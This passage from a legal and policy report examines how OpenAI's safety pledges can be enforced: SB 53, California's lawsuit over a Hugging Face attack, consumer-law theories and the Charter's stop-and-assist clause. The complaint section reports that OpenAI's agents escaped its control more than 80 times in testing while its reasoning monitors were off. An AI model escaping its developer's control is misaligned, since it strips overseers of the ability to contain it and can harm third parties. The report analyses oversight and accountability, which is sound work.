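SB 53 gives some of OpenAI's promises legal force. A large AI developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI published its SB 53 framework in May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, such as the ability to carry out the most dangerous cyberattacks, until it has adequate safeguards. The newer one omits this commitment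 and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released.

A company has reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce. OpenAI may still follow the older framework, and in August it paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached critical cyber capability. But if critics pushed to make the stop-and-assist clause legally binding, OpenAI would probably ask for narrower wording.

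### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in early September 2026. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

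The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and public nuisance, which means something that harms or endangers many people at once. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring.

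He did not base the case on charity law or the memorandum. In the introduction to the complaint, he does not mention the memorandum, the mission, the Charter or AGI. But he accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety "time and again", which is very close to what the rule on safety decisions forbids. When he approved the restructuring a year earlier, he promised to watch for OpenAI's "ongoing adherence to its charitable mission" (KPBS, 2025).

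Bonta probably had practical reasons for suing under other laws instead of the memorandum. The memorandum does not provide for fines, and the PBC, which ran the tests, is not a party to it. To win under the memorandum, he would have had to show that the nonprofit had failed to control its subsidiary, and perhaps that the tests were a "safety and security issue" as the parties understood that phrase. Under the laws he chose, he can sue both organisations directly and ask for penalties. He also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

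The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to a company of its size than either sum.

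According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases it had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. He also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

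That argument is reasonable against the nuisance claim, since the court may consider how careful other labs are. It is weaker against the claim about misleading statements, because another lab's accident does not make OpenAI's assurances accurate. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running during the tests that led to the attack. This helps Bonta if OpenAI had told the public otherwise.

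Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says in the complaint that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. If Bonta is right, the memorandum has given him little insight into the company, even though it entitles him to regular meetings.

### Using consumer law to enforce the Charter

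Other officials have turned to consumer law. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that in August a group of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under federal consumer protection law. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

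Consumer law could also apply to some of OpenAI's public pledges. If OpenAI kept the stop-and-assist clause on its website after privately deciding never to honour it, an attorney general could argue that the page was misleading. The attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI was giving people a false impression of its intentions, but not that AGI was near.

He would still face three problems. He would need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had decided, and they may never have discussed the clause. OpenAI could argue that nobody pays for ChatGPT because of a clause about helping competitors. And if he won, OpenAI could comply by deleting the clause, and he would then have to rely on the memorandum to stop it.

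### Why a duty tied to AGI is harder to enforce

Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He could cite a victim, a date and OpenAI's own account of events. Musk's request about GPT-4 wasn't based on any such event, and a case over the stop-and-assist clause probably wouldn't be either. The plaintiff would have to prove that a rival was close to AGI, which the rival might well deny.

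The time limit that defeated Musk's lawsuit would be especially hard to apply to such a case. Suppose a dissenting director of the nonprofit also had three years to sue, and did so in 2030 because OpenAI had never offered to help a leading rival. OpenAI could reply that the rival was already close to AGI in 2026, so the deadline had passed. If the director had sued in 2026, OpenAI could have replied that no rival was close yet. When progress is gradual, both replies can sound plausible, and nobody can say for certain when the three years began.

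Courts are also slow compared with the clause's timetable. Musk's federal case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and by then more than 26 months had passed since his first complaint. The Charter's typical trigger covers only the next two years, so the rival might already have built AGI by the time a court ruled. A plaintiff could ask for an emergency order instead, but would have to convince a judge early on that the case was likely to succeed, which Musk failed to do in March 2025.

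California's attorney general is best placed to bring such a case. He has ten years to sue over charitable assets. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, he could also demand records about unreleased models from both companies and compare them, which neither company can do itself. His complaint about OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas suggests he might wait months for those records, and he would then have to persuade a judge that they showed a rival close to AGI.
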